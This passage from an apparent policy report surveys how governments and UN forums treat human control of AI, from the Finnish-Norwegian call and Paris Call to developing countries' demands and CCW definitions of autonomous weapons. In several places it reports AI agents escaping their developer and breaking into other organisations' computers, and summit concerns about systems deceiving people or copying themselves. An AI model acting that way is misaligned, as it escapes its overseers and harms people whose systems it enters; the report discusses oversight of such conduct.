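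The two governments also disagree about regulation. India wants regulation done well and supported the December 2024 resolution on military AI. Russia voted against the resolution and sees no need for further rules on military AI. They disagree about the Security Council, too. Russia, a permanent member, doubts that the Council should handle AI. India used its speech on AI to ask for the Council's enlargement, as it has no permanent seat.

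### Whether anyone could check

If each state defines human control for itself, other states have no common standard for judging whether it exercises that control. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said he was horrified by reports that Russian drones had killed autonomously in Ukraine that August, and asked for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, according to The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ* (2026). Under Repkin's rule, Moscow could answer that an officer had chosen the area and launched the drones, and that this meets Russia's own definition of control.

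Nebenzya's test of whether a technology is in the wrong hands has the same defect. In 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told the Council that the intent of a technology's users matters, not its capabilities, according to the UN transcript. He meant Russia, so the two governments agree on the test but reach opposite results.

Russia replies that the law of war already binds everyone. Whatever weapon an army uses, it must distinguish civilians from fighters and may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Postnikov added that these duties fall on people, not on weapons. Amandeep Gill, Secretary-General Guterres's technology envoy, partly agrees. He said in October in Kommersant's *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026) that most of the necessary law exists and that the work is to connect it to AI. In Kommersant's second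 report of the interview, he also cited the Martens clause, under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect people where no treaty does. But Gill counts human control and accountability among the principles that states must observe, and Guterres wants a treaty.

The reply answers the charge of lawlessness. If a drone kills civilians in a market, investigators can ask whether the attack was lawful without first defining human control. But they can do so only after the attack, and they may struggle to identify anyone who is guilty, because war crimes generally require some form of intent or recklessness, and perhaps no one intended what the software did.

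The duty to review new weapons beforehand also applies to fewer states than Postnikov's account suggests. India never joined the protocol that contains Article 36. States that did join do not have to publish their reviews. In 2019 Russia withdrew its recognition of the commission that the protocol created to investigate serious violations. The law binds both countries, but each mostly judges for itself whether it complies.

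A treaty would not solve all of this, because an inspector who examined a drone in a warehouse would learn little about whether it waits for human approval before a strike. That depends on its software, which an army can change overnight. But a common definition of human control would change what counts as evidence. If the rule required an operator to see each target before a strike, investigators who recovered a drone's computer could look for signs that it had sent anyone an image of the target.

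## European states and other middle powers: international oversight of advanced AI

Russia and India would let each state decide what human control means, but the leaders behind the Finnish-Norwegian call want a common standard and someone outside the developer's country to check compliance. Most of their countries have no leading AI laboratory to regulate.

Støre explained his impatience a week before the launch, arguing in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Norway's arms makers need a state licence to export their products, but in most of the world a company can train a frontier model without any government's permission.

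### What the call asks for

The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland makes separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members.

The call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It describes the testing as "mandatory", which is a little odd in a request to companies, because only a government can oblige a company to test its models. Like the American checks before release, these tests could come too late to stop an escape like the one at OpenAI, unless evaluators could examine the test environment as well as the model.

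The call is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It does not define a serious incident. With a broad definition, governments would receive thousands of reports about misbehaving chatbots, but with a narrow one, a laboratory might never report an agent that escaped and did no damage.

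The call's request to UN members is its most ambitious and most hedged. It asks them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can shut down a power grid without human help. If the institution had set a threshold for such attacks, it could have the result checked and convene governments. The call does not say who would choose the threshold, whether the laboratory would have to report the result, or what, if anything, governments could do beyond talking, such as ordering the laboratory to stop.

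Støre's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is a limited guide to overseeing AI. The agency's inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The nearest equivalent to uranium is probably the large stock of advanced chips needed for training. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, had already asked whether the nuclear comparison offers lessons or a false equivalence. The comparison also raises a political difficulty, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The same arrangement for AI would exempt the leading countries from mandatory inspections.

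### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatories differ because some counted leaders and others counted countries. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries.

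Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but her signature does not commit the EU's 27 member states, and the leaders of only eight of them signed.

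The official list included Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, which held elected seats on the Security Council that year, but not France or any other permanent member. The call stayed open to other leaders, but none is known to have joined by early December. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres backed the call on the day of its launch and, in nearly the same words as its text, urged states to explore the institution.

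### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Many of these governments had already signed statements about control at the AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that developers should make and use AI safely. They also promised policies including transparency and testing, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. The declaration named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk, meaning that an AI system might pursue something its makers did not want and they might be unable to stop it.

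Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more explicit at the Seoul summit of May 2024, recognising that a system could pose severe risks if it evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The "capability thresholds" in the Finnish-Norwegian call resemble these risk levels, except that an international institution might set them instead of the companies.

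Human control over AI nearly disappeared as a subject at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025) set six priorities covering access, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. One was to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", but none concerned people's ability to stop or correct it. Sixty-one countries signed, including China and India, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

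The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's communique. Vice President Vance told the summit that regulation should encourage the technology and not strangle it. By contrast, The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quoted Downing Street as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street also denied that it was following Washington.

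At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration focused on wider access and voluntary cooperation. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no specific demand about loss of control. More governments signed as the declarations' demands became weaker, although Bletchley had also been a smaller, invitation-only meeting. The summits had largely stopped discussing how to prevent AI agents from breaking into other people's computers by the time agents were doing so that summer.

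### France

France hosted the summit that played down human control of AI, yet 19 months later it brought the subject to the Security Council. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot told the meeting that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and create a global mechanism. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he drew comparisons with the start of the atomic age and the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

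Emmanuel Macron pursued a less formal arrangement. On 9 November he gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including the American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security. All except France had also signed the September call. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society organisations.

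The Paris Call is much more specific than the September text about what each party should do. The developers promised to:

- tell the public what their most advanced models can do, where they fail and what risks are known;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- build in ways of interrupting them;
- strengthen their own internal supervision.

The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and their policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. The signatories will only study a mechanism for international cooperation instead of creating the proposed UN institution.

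Macron listed "independent, public assessment" first among the results in the statement translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Such assessment affects the power as well as the safety of a country in France's position, which would otherwise have to rely on what a company or a foreign agency told it. The public repository would help governments that have no evaluators of their own, but only with results that developers do not consider sensitive, and developers probably consider results related to biological weapons or hacking sensitive.

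The Paris Call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions. Global News counted Japan as a supporter, but Japan is not on the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office released. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

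### Britain

Britain signed neither text, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined Macron's meeting remotely. Its aims are close to those of the signatories. In a speech to the Security Council in September, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing of frontier models, enough transparency for governments to see what companies are doing, and resilience (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By resilience he meant stronger defences for computer networks, infrastructure and banks, because people could misuse even a model that had passed every test. A state can build those defences without international agreement.

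Miliband wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", and Britain hopes to negotiate them in the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always retain control over them. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

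10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails of a "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants the G20 to agree. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. The remaining guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and that they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is unusually close to a definition of control. It would cover a weapon or an AI agent, but it requires people to supervise the system, not to approve each act.

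The government has warned of a tipping point in AI risks, but the leaders will not meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until then. His institute was to publish draft international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami.

In the meantime, Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Miliband said the institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories. In October, Britain renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that covers common standards, confidential exchange of information and possibly joint evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Britain's closeness to Washington may also help explain why it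 prefers standards to a new institution, since the institute's influence depends on continued access to American companies.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea has done as much as any middle power to put AI on the agenda in the General Assembly, in the Security Council and at its own summit. At the Council's 2025 debate, President Lee repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which may turn on its owner when it grows up. But South Korea did not sign the September call or the Paris one.

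A South Korean law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest AI models to assess and reduce the models' risks and report to the government. President Lee Jae Myung also wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In 2025, his government chose five teams led by Korean companies to compete for public support in building a national model.

Singapore did sign in September. It tries to keep American and Chinese experts talking to each other, and in 2025 it gathered researchers from both countries and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* lists control as one of three research areas, covering ways to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves. Engineers can work on these methods without settling which government is in charge. This suits a small state that trades with both powers.

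Both countries also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members compare testing methods. Britain coordinates the network, and the United States is a member but China is not. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the new name as reflecting long-term priorities. The change removed the word "safety", as the United States had done with its own institute that year. The Paris Call relies on the network for its common evaluation framework.

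### Why some of them also fund their own models

These countries have reason to want a say in how advanced AI is controlled, both because accidents can cross borders and because they depend on American AI. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. The G7 leaders met in France three days later. Macron welcomed Washington's recognition of the danger but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the restricted models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

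Two months later, a memo from Uppsala University (2026) described the choice facing mid-sized economies. If they adopt foreign models, the state that controls those models can restrict the service or withhold the best versions, but if they avoid foreign models, they may fall irreversibly behind. The memo recommends that these economies pool chips, energy, talent and data, and build frontier models together.

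Governments differ in how far they have gone in building their own AI capacity. Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, wants Europe to have secure computing power, much as Finland keeps emergency stocks of essential goods, and insists in *AI and a Case for European Confidence* that this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, though later versions adapt open models from American and Chinese companies. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in the developer Cohere. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," Prime Minister Mark Carney said. France, Germany and the European Commission planned a joint non-profit, the European Frontier AI Initiative, and the think tank CFG urged them to focus on making models more reliable.

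Engineers who can build a large model can also examine somebody else's, so this spending may strengthen oversight. Canada is putting another $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). But a government with a leading domestic AI company also has a reason to regulate it lightly. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of foundation models. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The three governments did not prevail, but others may take the same position once they own part of a frontier laboratory.

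### Whether it can work without Washington and Beijing

International inspectors would need access to the leading AI laboratories, nearly all of which are in the United States or China. The United States has rejected any global regulator, and China asks for rules through the UN without offering to admit inspectors. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* similarly questioned whether the Paris Call could be effective, since the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it.

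One reply is that states can join a treaty later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France or China, and both joined in 1992. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the most nuclear weapons, were parties from the start.

Foreign evaluators might also test American models by agreement with the developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris although the US government did not. But the US government could end that access. If the Commerce Department treated it as an export, as it treated foreign customers' access in June, the developers would have to withdraw it.

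The EU has more leverage because it controls entry to its market. Its AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch wanted something close to this instead of a slow world treaty, though he also told cash.ch that the prospect of prison would soon end irresponsible behaviour by company bosses. The Act mainly governs models on the European market, so it is much weaker against models that companies use only internally.

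Carney suggested a different kind of body to other leaders, a "technology stability" board. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reported that he wants the United States, China, France and Canada to work together on regulation. The board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board, whose members include the United States and China, agrees on standards for banks, and national authorities decide how to apply them. It has no treaty and no power to compel anyone. Kratsios would find a similar board for AI easier to accept than an inspectorate, since each government would keep control of its own companies. However, bank supervisors had worked together for decades before the Financial Stability Board existed, while many countries still have no office that could supervise a frontier AI laboratory.

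The objection is therefore strongest against verification. A group of willing states could write standards and exchange incident reports without either power, and companies that want to sell to them would have some reason to cooperate. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is harder, because someone has to know that it has, and the developer holds the evidence. Without American cooperation, the proposed institution might have learned of July's escape only when Hugging Face, the victim, made it public.

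## Developing countries: control shared more equally

The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call want outsiders to check the companies that build frontier models. Many developing countries have the more basic worry that nearly all the people who control AI live elsewhere. If a few companies in two countries supervise the most capable systems, humanity as a whole does not control AI. Suppose a hospital in Malawi uses an American company's model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The company's engineers monitor the system, correct it and can switch it off, so it is under human control by almost any definition. But Malawi's health ministry can't see the test results or refuse an update.

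António Guterres made a similar argument when he opened the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. He said that the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems were held by "a handful of companies" and a handful of countries, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He added that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures.

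Developing countries usually ask for a mix of two kinds of shared control, which have different consequences for safety. In the first, governments would share authority over the rules that a developer must follow, and the developer could still stop a misbehaving system at once. In the second, many more governments and companies would have powerful systems of their own, and each would have to be able to stop the systems it had.

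### Limits on large companies

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked the companies directly when he opened the General Assembly's debate on 22 September 2026, saying that a handful of "techno-oligarchs" wanted to revive neoliberalism in digital form, without rules or transparency. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted him as saying that they were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. In the Portuguese text printed in Veja's *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*, the race has no ethical *brakes*, which is closer to the language of control.

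The Panel cannot make rules, so companies can ignore it without breaking any. Lula's complaint is therefore as much about the UN's lack of power as about the companies' conduct. Diario Huarpe's *Lula denuncia la parálisis de la ONU* lists remedies from the rest of the passage, which mostly concern online platforms. They include restraints on algorithms that harm families, Brazil's laws protecting children and women online, and fair pay for people who create content. They would do little about an AI agent that escapes its developer.

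Still, a country without a frontier laboratory can discipline a foreign company if its market is big enough. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than a month, until the company complied with the court's orders. Indonesia now requires high-risk platforms to keep out children under 16. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said in Geneva that platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months. Malawi's market is far smaller, so it needs allies or common rules to get the same result.

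### Computing power and skills

The most common request in Geneva was for the means to build and use AI. Uganda's minister said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Malawi's minister asked for investment in energy, computing and skills. Pakistan's minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said that "inclusion without investment is an empty promise" and asked for open models and shared computing facilities.

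Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. African governments had already proposed their own $60 billion fund in a declaration that 49 countries adopted in Kigali in 2025. More than 20 states have nominated centres for a UN-supported network that shares expertise. China courts developing countries with training programmes and open models.

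Computing power lets a government run a model on its own machines, which protects it against a foreign cut-off, but only people with the skills to test the model can determine whether it is safe. UN agencies have so far concentrated more on tools and research than on building these skills. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that a survey of the agencies' AI work had counted 508 tools and 498 research products, but only 152 entries for training and reporting on outcomes.

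Mali's minister asked who controls the data that AI systems learn from, and claimed a sovereign right for countries of the Global South to collect, store and analyse their own. But Mali has a military government. If it gained control of Malians' data, power would move from foreign companies to the country's rulers, and ordinary Malians might have no more say than before. Who holds control is therefore a question within countries as well as between them. Domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussion in Geneva, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

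### A voice in writing the rules

Khawaja wanted countries that had "just started climbing" to write norms and technical standards with those already at the top. The minister from the Maldives, which has about half a million people, said his country had not come "to be a footnote". Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said many states were eager to "finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

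An equal seat at the Dialogue still gave each minister only a few minutes to speak, and the co-chairs closed the ministers' session with some governments still waiting. Larger developing countries can also take part in other forums. France included Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya in the discussions around its G7 summit in June, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Chad and Malawi receive fewer such invitations, so the UN matters more to them.

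The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa, had argued a year earlier that the UN should be at the centre of any global system of AI governance. Its leaders adopted a statement to this effect in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. They said the system should address the risks of AI as well as the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South. They also wanted it to respect national laws and help developing countries acquire the capacity they lack.

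The statement challenges concentrated power less than it may seem to. China, one of the two countries that lead AI development, signed it. Respect for national laws would leave China in charge of its own laboratories and give Brazil or South Africa no right to inspect them. To show what shared control looks like, the group could begin with the frontier developers in its own member countries.

Developing countries also disagree about which UN body should make the rules. Brazil told the Security Council in September 2025 that the General Assembly "remains the appropriate forum", according to the United Nations' *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council*. A year later, Brazil's President Lula called the veto the UN Charter's original sin. Nepal and Guatemala wanted the Council to act, though Nepal warned in the 2025 debate that countries reliant on foreign platforms could be sidelined.

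### A testing ground for weapons

Some governments also see inequality in who develops military AI and who it is used against. Malaysia told the Council in 2025 that it was deeply concerned by reports that Israel was using Gaza as a testing ground for AI-assisted weapons and surveillance. Brazil cited reports that AI had helped compile target lists there that may have included hundreds of civilians. Israel's military says such systems only assist its analysts, who must check targets independently.

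Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said in the same debate that during that year's fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He also warned that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy.

These complaints involve different kinds of control. A munition that picks its own target raises the question of whether a person decided at all. For computer-generated target lists, Brazil said that a human being must always make the final choice. That rule has the same weakness as any rule that requires only an officer's approval.

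The Global Dialogue could not take up this demand because it covers only civilian AI. Iraq's minister raised it anyway, asking that AI be "only a tool for life", and Guterres called for a ban on "killer robots" in his opening speech. The Dialogue gives small states a more equal voice than other forums do, but it excludes military AI, the issue on which some of them feel most exposed.

### Human control at the Geneva Dialogue

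More than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Many speakers endorsed human control or oversight but meant different things by those terms.

Khawaja gave the most exact account. She said Pakistan's national policy puts a human "in the loop", so that AI supports human decisions and does not replace them; a human "on the loop", through built-in oversight; and a human "in command", who bears the final legal responsibility. The policy combines arrangements that other governments treat as alternatives. But a Pakistani official can be legally responsible for a foreign model without being able to inspect or change it, so keeping a human in command depends on access that Pakistan may not have.

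Guterres said that machines can inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "but humans must decide and answer". India wanted to preserve human oversight, and Indonesia wanted it to be central to AI governance. Thailand's minister asked whether countries could embrace AI while "remaining in control".

Some speakers addressed loss of control in the stricter sense. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, several leaders warned that top companies were moving towards self-improving AI and reducing human control. They argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

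The US representative unintentionally supported the complaint about a few companies. She argued for voluntary cooperation with industry because, she said, industry is "intimately aware" of where AI is heading and "Government is not." If even the US government depends on the companies for this knowledge, a ministry in Malawi or Nepal is in a much worse position.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary, which is their own account and not a negotiated text. The first is that AI has great promise if countries build capacity and weigh the risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can "develop, govern and benefit from AI". The third is that human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no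 government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions human control or human oversight, although oversight was in the title of one of the Dialogue's thematic discussions. The second comes closest, because it treats countries as very unequal in their ability to govern AI. The co-chairs were more direct in their closing remarks, saying that the Scientific Panel's first report had found many countries still unable to test, audit or oversee AI systems.

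### Safety rules and catching up

Hafid ended her speech in Geneva with the phrase "capacity before compliance". Indonesia does not want to meet standards written for richer countries before it has the engineers and regulators to apply them. Malawi's minister described the same difficulty as an "impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind.

Other governments see common rules as helpful. Rwanda's minister said that African entrepreneurs struggle to expand when every market has a different rulebook. Zimbabwe proposed that countries recognise each other's ethical standards, and Somalia, then an elected member of the Security Council, said that no country or regional bloc could govern AI alone. Guatemala had gone furthest in 2025, when it suggested that the Council consider red lines against AI that improves itself, copies itself without human direction or helps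 to make weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*.

Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026, while Brazil, India, Indonesia and Pakistan did not. The call also promises expertise to every region, so a government that wants capacity can support it without changing its priorities. Kenya is the only African member of the international network where governments compare AI testing methods.

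The fear of falling behind is more justified for some rules than for others. A duty to test frontier models before release would fall on companies like OpenAI and its Chinese rivals, and hardly any developing country has a company that would have to comply. A rule requiring every hospital to audit the AI it uses would be much harder on a country like Malawi. Governments also have reason to suspect that safety will become a reason to withhold technology. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited security when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models.

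### Does access delay safety?

The main argument against putting access first is that power stations, data centres and university departments take years to build, while AI agents are already breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face two days after the Geneva Dialogue closed on 7 July. If "capacity before compliance" applied to frontier developers too, the most dangerous systems would go unregulated while the rest of the world caught up.

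A crowded agenda can have a similar effect. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a civil-society group, asked the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and deal with harms that people in the Global South already suffer. Those harms deserve attention, but two days of short speeches on languages, electricity, jobs and children left little time to work out who should stop an AI agent that has escaped.

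Developing countries can reply that a state without expertise cannot supervise AI. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research group Digital Futures Lab in Goa, told the Dialogue that one of the least-discussed divides was "the lack of oversight capacity", as eTrade for all reported. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026. A poorer government might not have noticed such a break-in, and might have had nobody who could act on a warning from a foreign laboratory. An international system for reporting incidents would work badly if half its members lacked the expertise to understand the reports.

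This reply is convincing for one kind of capacity, the ability to check AI systems. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* reports that experts at a series of workshops went further, saying that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. That is too strong, since most countries regulate airliners and medicines they could not make, using trained inspectors and tests by foreign agencies whose methods they can check. A few dozen engineers who could do this work for AI would cost far less than a national frontier model, and a government could hire them without waiting for data centres to be built.

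## The dispute over weapons: what a human must decide

Brazil, Malaysia and Pakistan raised their complaints about AI in war at the Security Council, but the talks that could produce rules for weapons take place in Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Nearly all of them say that people must keep control over the use of force. They disagree about when a person has to exercise that control and what exactly the person has to decide.

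An officer marks a square, ten kilometres on each side, around a road behind enemy lines. She sets an attack drone to search it for military vehicles for up to an hour, then launches it. The drone's software compares the camera's images with stored ones, picks out a vehicle and steers the drone into it. The enemy is jamming the radio, so nobody can see the vehicle before the drone hits it or call the drone back. If the drone finds nothing within the hour, it disarms itself and crashes.

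### The drone under each formula

This drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system under the working description that the CCW's expert group agreed on in September 2026, because the officer gave it only a class of targets and left it to select among them. The description would not have covered the drone if she had found a particular column of trucks and sent the drone after it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this reading on record shortly before the group adopted the description, according to a UN transcript.

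Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British advocacy group, introduced in 2013. The group chose "meaningful" to rule out empty forms of control, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The drone is illegal if the phrase means that a person must judge each target, but it may be legal if limits on the target, the place and the time are enough.

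The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked out detailed rules of the second kind. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon that people's presence can trigger, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These rules would allow a drone that targets only tanks, but not one that targets "military vehicles", because an army may use a civilian bus to move soldiers in the morning and return it to its route by noon. The drone would then still be targeting the bus when it was carrying commuters.

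The American formula comes from a Pentagon directive, last revised in January 2023, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Almost every word makes this looser than a requirement for human control. Control suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does, whereas an officer can finish exercising judgment before launch. "Levels" implies that the amount of judgment can vary, and "appropriate" lets the military decide how much. "The use of force" can refer to the whole mission instead of each strike. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that the law of war does not require human control as such, only that weapons do what commanders intend.

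The directive does require an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request instructions. Senior officials must normally approve the weapon before development and again before use. The drone would comply with the directive if it had been through those reviews.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW expert group's working draft of that December, combined the two sides' terms by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, to stop the system from significantly changing its own mission, and to make sure that it can be switched off in time or else destroys or disables itself. The drone meets all these requirements even when its radio is jammed, because its timer replaces the off switch. But the draft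 also prohibited weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The officer can probably anticipate what the drone will hit on a desert track, but she may not be able to on a road into a town, so whether the drone is lawful could depend on where she uses it.

The final report of September 2026 describes "control and human judgment" as necessary for complying with the law. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting that prepared the November conference. The drone passes more easily under this version, which no longer bans unpredictable effects. The new word order may also matter, because "human" now clearly describes only the judgement, and a government could argue that the timer and the map square supply the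 control. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event held that week on human control and "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

China accepts the most demanding phrase and applies it to very few weapons. It has consistently held that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But in a working paper of July 2022 it said that an *unacceptable* autonomous weapon has at least five features:

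- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

The drone is lethal. It arguably lacks the second feature, because an officer chose the area and the type of target. It also ends its own mission after an hour, looks only for vehicles, and doesn't learn. A weapon with all five features would break the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, and probably no general would want it. China can therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

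### How the Geneva text shrank

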